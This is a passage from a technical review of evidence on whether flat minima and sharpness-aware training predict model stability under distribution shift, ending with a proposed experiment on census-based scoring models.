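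Without such an assumption, flatness in the weights is weak evidence about a model's sensitivity to small changes in its inputs. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) demonstrates this with a certificate that Walter and colleagues published in 2026, which uses the flatness of a classifier's last layer to give a guarantee about its inputs. The example has three identical training records at $x=1$, two from class 1 and one from class 0. The best model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, and the average gradient is then zero only because the three records' gradients cancel. Moving a class-1 record from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, while the certificate allows a rise of only 0.000011. The same kind of cancellation can make a group's average gradient small while its individual members remain sensitive.

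The problem also appears in trained networks. In five image classifiers, Opazo moved the internal features of each of 2,048 images in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For movements of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term in all 10,240 cases.

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound that resembles the weight-ball method more closely. The target loss is at most the highest training loss within a weight ball, plus half of a divergence between the source and target, plus a sampling-error term. However, for any loss between 0 and 1, half of that divergence already limits how much the average loss can rise from source to target, for every model, flat or sharp. The weight ball therefore helps only to bound the difference between the loss on the training sample and the loss on the source population. The sampling-error term also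 grows with the number of weights. For a network with 23 million weights and 10,000 images, the part due to the weights is about 50, even if the ball's radius is a third of the width of the whole weight space.

### Experiments in favour

The practical results are better than the theorems. SWAD, the training method in the same paper, averages the weights from every training step between the point where the loss on held-out data stops improving and the point where it clearly gets worse. Cha and colleagues tested it on five collections of images in which the test images come from an unfamiliar source, such as sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. SWAD's average accuracy was 66.9%, against 63.3% for ordinary training and 65.3% for the best rival method on each collection.

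SWAD's models were also flatter than models from ordinary training or SAM. But the paper measured flatness as the average rise in loss over 100 random weight changes, which mostly miss the worst direction. Averaging weights also smooths out the noise of individual training steps, so flatness may not explain all of the improvement.

Zou and colleagues looked for the correlation directly. They trained 60 ordinary models for each unfamiliar style in the collection that includes sketches, and compared 18 models on tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Flatter models tended to be more accurate in both cases, though the sharpness measure covered only the last layer. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports moderate to strong correlations between sharpness and error on five of six unfamiliar sets of recordings.

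*Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) compares SAM with Adam on four shifts and reports an average improvement of 4.76% in relative terms, or 3.4 percentage points. About two thirds of the total gain came from one dataset, in which the target images of digits had brighter pixels. SAM's learning rate was also ten times Adam's, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to flatness.

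The largest gains are against adversarial attacks that make tiny changes to images. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues measured 25.4% accuracy under attack for a network trained with SAM, against 11.4% with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 3.4% with Adam. Accuracy under attack rose as they increased SAM's radius from 0.1 to 0.4. They also tested networks on CIFAR-10, a similar set of images in ten classes, with ordinary corruptions such as fog and snow:

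| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Clean | Under attack | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% | 29.6% |
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 34.9% |
| SAM, radius 0.3 | 95.4% | 47.8% | 32.6% |
| ASAM, radius 0.3 | 95.4% | 39.9% | 36.7% |
| Training on attacked images ($L_2$) | 89.2% | 84.8% | 23.1% |

SAM beat SGD under attack but did slightly worse on corrupted images. Training on attacked images gave the best result under attack and the worst on corrupted images. This pattern fits the layer argument, which links weight changes to small changes in individual inputs and is much weaker for large ones. A lender's move to a new population is more like a large change.

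To explain SAM's gain, Zhang and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with one reliable input, which a small attack can't flip, and $n$ weak inputs, which it can. They calculate that SAM raises the reliable input's relative weight, compared with ordinary training, by a factor of about $1+\tfrac23\varepsilon^2$ when that input's weight can move by $\varepsilon$. But the proof uses $e^{-w^2}$ where their data distribution gives $e^{-w^2/(2n)}$, and correcting this changes the factor to $1+\varepsilon^2/(3n)$. With 100 weak inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the increase is 0.08% instead of 17%. SAM still favours the reliable input, but by far too little to explain the experiments.

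### Flat models that do worse

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the broadest test up to 2024. They measured worst-case sharpness with proportional radii, so rescaling the weights can't explain their results. They tested whether sharpness correlates strongly with test error, or at least whether the flattest models do well. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares models two at a time. It is 1 if sharpness and error rank every pair the same way, −1 if they rank every pair in opposite ways, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

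They found no support for either claim in three collections of models:

- **56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet.** Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative, both on ordinary test images and on shifted ones.
- **72 versions of CLIP.** These were one image model with broad prior training and 71 versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet. Flatter versions consistently made *more* errors on artistic renditions, sketches and unusually difficult photographs.
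- **50 BERT language models.** These differed only in their random seeds. On one shifted test their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, yet the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04 on any test.

A smaller experiment with 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 gave mixed results. Among convolutional networks with the same data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), flatter models had lower error. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation between sharpness and error was either 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the sharpness measure first standardized the size of the raw outputs. The trend was even less clear for errors on corrupted images.

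Later work adds to the evidence against the hypothesis. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained networks from the same ten sets of starting weights with and without common forms of regularization. On CIFAR-10, their plain convolutional network scored 34.6 on a measure of sharpness and classified 58.6% of corrupted images correctly. With SAM, sharpness rose to 75.1 and accuracy on corrupted images to 66.3%. With SAM and data augmentation, they rose to 4,971 and 71.4%. But sharpness and accuracy didn't always rise together. On CIFAR-100, weight decay made the network sharper and slightly less accurate on corrupted images. On a larger dataset, SAM alone made the network slightly flatter, with almost no change in accuracy on corrupted images.

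Saturation may explain much of this result. The plain network classified essentially all its training images correctly but only 72% of the test images, and it was overconfident. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that once a model fits its training data, the sharpness of its cross-entropy loss keeps falling towards zero as the model becomes more confident. A memorizing network can therefore look very flat. The gradient of an average prediction also shrinks towards zero as confidence grows.

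*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) cites an earlier study of more than 10,000 models, in which two measures that combined sharpness with the size of the weights reached rank correlations of only 0.360 and 0.398. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) and *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) report stronger correlations for new measures, the latter on 1,152 models. But those correlations are with the gap between training and test performance on data from the same distribution, so they don't show whether a better measure of sharpness would predict behaviour under shift. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) measures flatness in the loss on attacked images, because flatness in the ordinary loss shouldn't be expected to track robustness to attacks. This works if the developer can generate the shifted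 data, as with an attack, but a lender can't generate New York's applicants in advance.

### Why the correlation changes sign

The learning rate explains part of the disagreement. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that higher learning rates tend to produce flatter models. A high learning rate often helps a network trained from scratch to generalize, so flatter models look better. But when a developer fine-tunes CLIP, a high learning rate overwrites features that the model learned from a much larger dataset and that helped it handle unfamiliar images, so flatter models look worse. In both cases, sharpness can correlate with generalization only because the learning rate affects both.

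A deeper problem is that the right measure of sharpness depends on the data. The paper illustrates this with a *diagonal linear network*, which multiplies each input $x_i$ by $\beta_i = u_iv_i$ and adds up the results, so it is linear in the inputs but has two weights for each one. With a suitable choice of proportional radii, and inputs that are uncorrelated and equally scaled, average-case sharpness at a perfect fit is proportional to $\|\beta\|_1$ and worst-case sharpness to $\|\beta\|_\infty$. The two measures can rank solutions differently. For example, $\beta = (1,0,0,0)$ has a smaller $L_1$ norm than $\beta = (0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ (1 against 2) but a larger $L_\infty$ norm (1 against 0.5). The $L_1$ norm is the better guide to error on new data if only a few inputs matter, and the $L_\infty$ norm is better if all of them matter about equally.

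The same is true of average predictions. Suppose every input has a mean of 1. If the first input's mean rises by 10% in the new population, the first model's average prediction rises by 0.10 and the second's by 0.05. If all four means rise by 10%, the average predictions rise by 0.10 and 0.20. Which model is more stable therefore depends on the kind of shift expected.

### A direct test

None of these studies compares the worst-case change in $F$ with the real change. Such an experiment would take fairly little compute. A researcher could train several hundred small networks on census records from one state, varying the learning rate, amount of regularization and length of training, and then apply each network to the other states. For every network and group, they would record the real change in the average score, the first-order estimate from the whole group's gradient, and the largest rise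 and fall that a search finds inside the ball.

Andriushchenko and colleagues provide a suitable search method, Auto-PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps and adjusts their size automatically. About 20 steps were usually enough in their experiments. For networks this small, interval bounds or linear relaxation could give an upper bound on how far the search falls short of the true worst case.

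The researcher would first check coverage by choosing $\rho$ so that the worst case covers the real change for, say, 95% of networks in half of the states, and then counting how often the same $\rho$ covers the change in the other half. The spread of required radii would show whether any fixed $\rho$ could work well for all the networks.

The second is ranking, which Kendall's correlation can measure separately for each shift and group. A small version of this test is possible with the earlier model $\sigma(wx+b)$, when the share of the population at $x=1$ rises from 50% to 60% and the rest are at $x=-1$:

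| Model | Length of the gradient of $F$ | Standard deviation of source scores | Real change in $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w=0$, $b=0$ | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| $w=1$, $b=0$ | 0.197 | 0.231 | 0.046 |
| $w=10$, $b=0$ | 0.00005 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| $w=1$, $b=2$ | 0.143 | 0.111 | 0.022 |
| $w=1$, $b=4$ | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.004 |

As before, the gradient ranks the three models with $b=0$ in the reverse order of their real changes, a correlation of −1. It ranks the three with $w=1$ in the correct order, a correlation of 1. Across all five models, the correlation is −0.4. A study could therefore find a positive or a negative correlation depending on how its models differ, so it should report results within groups of similar models as well as overall.

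The standard deviation of the scores ranks all five correctly, partly because this population has only two kinds of record and the shift changes only their proportions. Still, it needs no gradient or radius, so weight perturbation should have to outperform both it and other simple predictors, such as the learning rate, in the full experiment.

The target samples also have to be large enough. With 10,000 people in a group, the standard error of the average score can be as high as 0.005, so a real change of less than about 0.01 would be hard to distinguish from noise.

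A good ranking still wouldn't prove that training with the penalty makes a model more stable. To test that, the researcher could train matched networks, as Mason-Williams and colleagues did, from the same starting weights and with the records in the same order. One network in each pair would have only the source-gap penalty, and the other would also have the worst-case terms. If the two had similar accuracy, source gaps and average scores, a smaller real change in the second network would be evidence that the perturbation itself helps.
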